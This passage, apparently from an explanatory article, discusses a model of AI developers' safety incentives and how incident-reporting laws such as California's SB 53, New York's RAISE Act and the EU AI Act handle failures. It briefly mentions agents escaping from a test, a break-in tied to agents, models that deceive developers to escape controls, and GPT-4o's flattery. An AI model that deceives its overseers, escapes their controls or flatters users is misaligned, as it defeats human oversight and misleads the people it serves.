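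The main version of the model assumes that the developer pays nothing for accidents, so *s* and *R* are both zero for the developer. An extension in which the developer is liable gives similar results. *V* is also zero, because the firms and the developer buy their safety data instead of gathering it from accidents. The model therefore shows that a developer can neglect safety without any interest in failure data, and that customers who bear the losses from failures can push the developer toward safety. It covers small, frequent errors but not catastrophes, and it doesn't fit a break-in at a company that was never a customer.

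### What incident reporting laws pass on

Laws on reporting AI incidents are new, and they cover only the most serious failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, is broadly similar, and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

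The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible fixes to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Most of the failures in this section would fall outside these laws. California's definition covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and other harm that comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, but it might qualify under a separate provision on models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, though only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. GPT-4o's flattery would not qualify. European law also covers serious harm to property and breaches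 of fundamental rights, but it does not cover near misses either.

None of the four laws requires a developer to share its lessons with rivals. California's emergency office will publish an annual summary of the reports from 2027, but the office must combine them and remove the companies' names. A rival could learn from the summary that agents had escaped from a test somewhere, but probably not how to stop its own agents from escaping. Aviation's reporting schemes give airlines much more useful information.

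In 2026 rivals learned more from what companies chose to publish. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in described the weaknesses in enough detail for other developers to check their own systems, which raised *W*, the social value of the lesson. But Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures about its agents as evidence against it, so a company's lawyers may advise it to publish less. Withholding incidents is also risky, because Bonta faults OpenAI in the same complaint for those it did not disclose. A law could make disclosure safer by protecting a developer's analysis in the way American aviation law protects crash investigators' conclusions.
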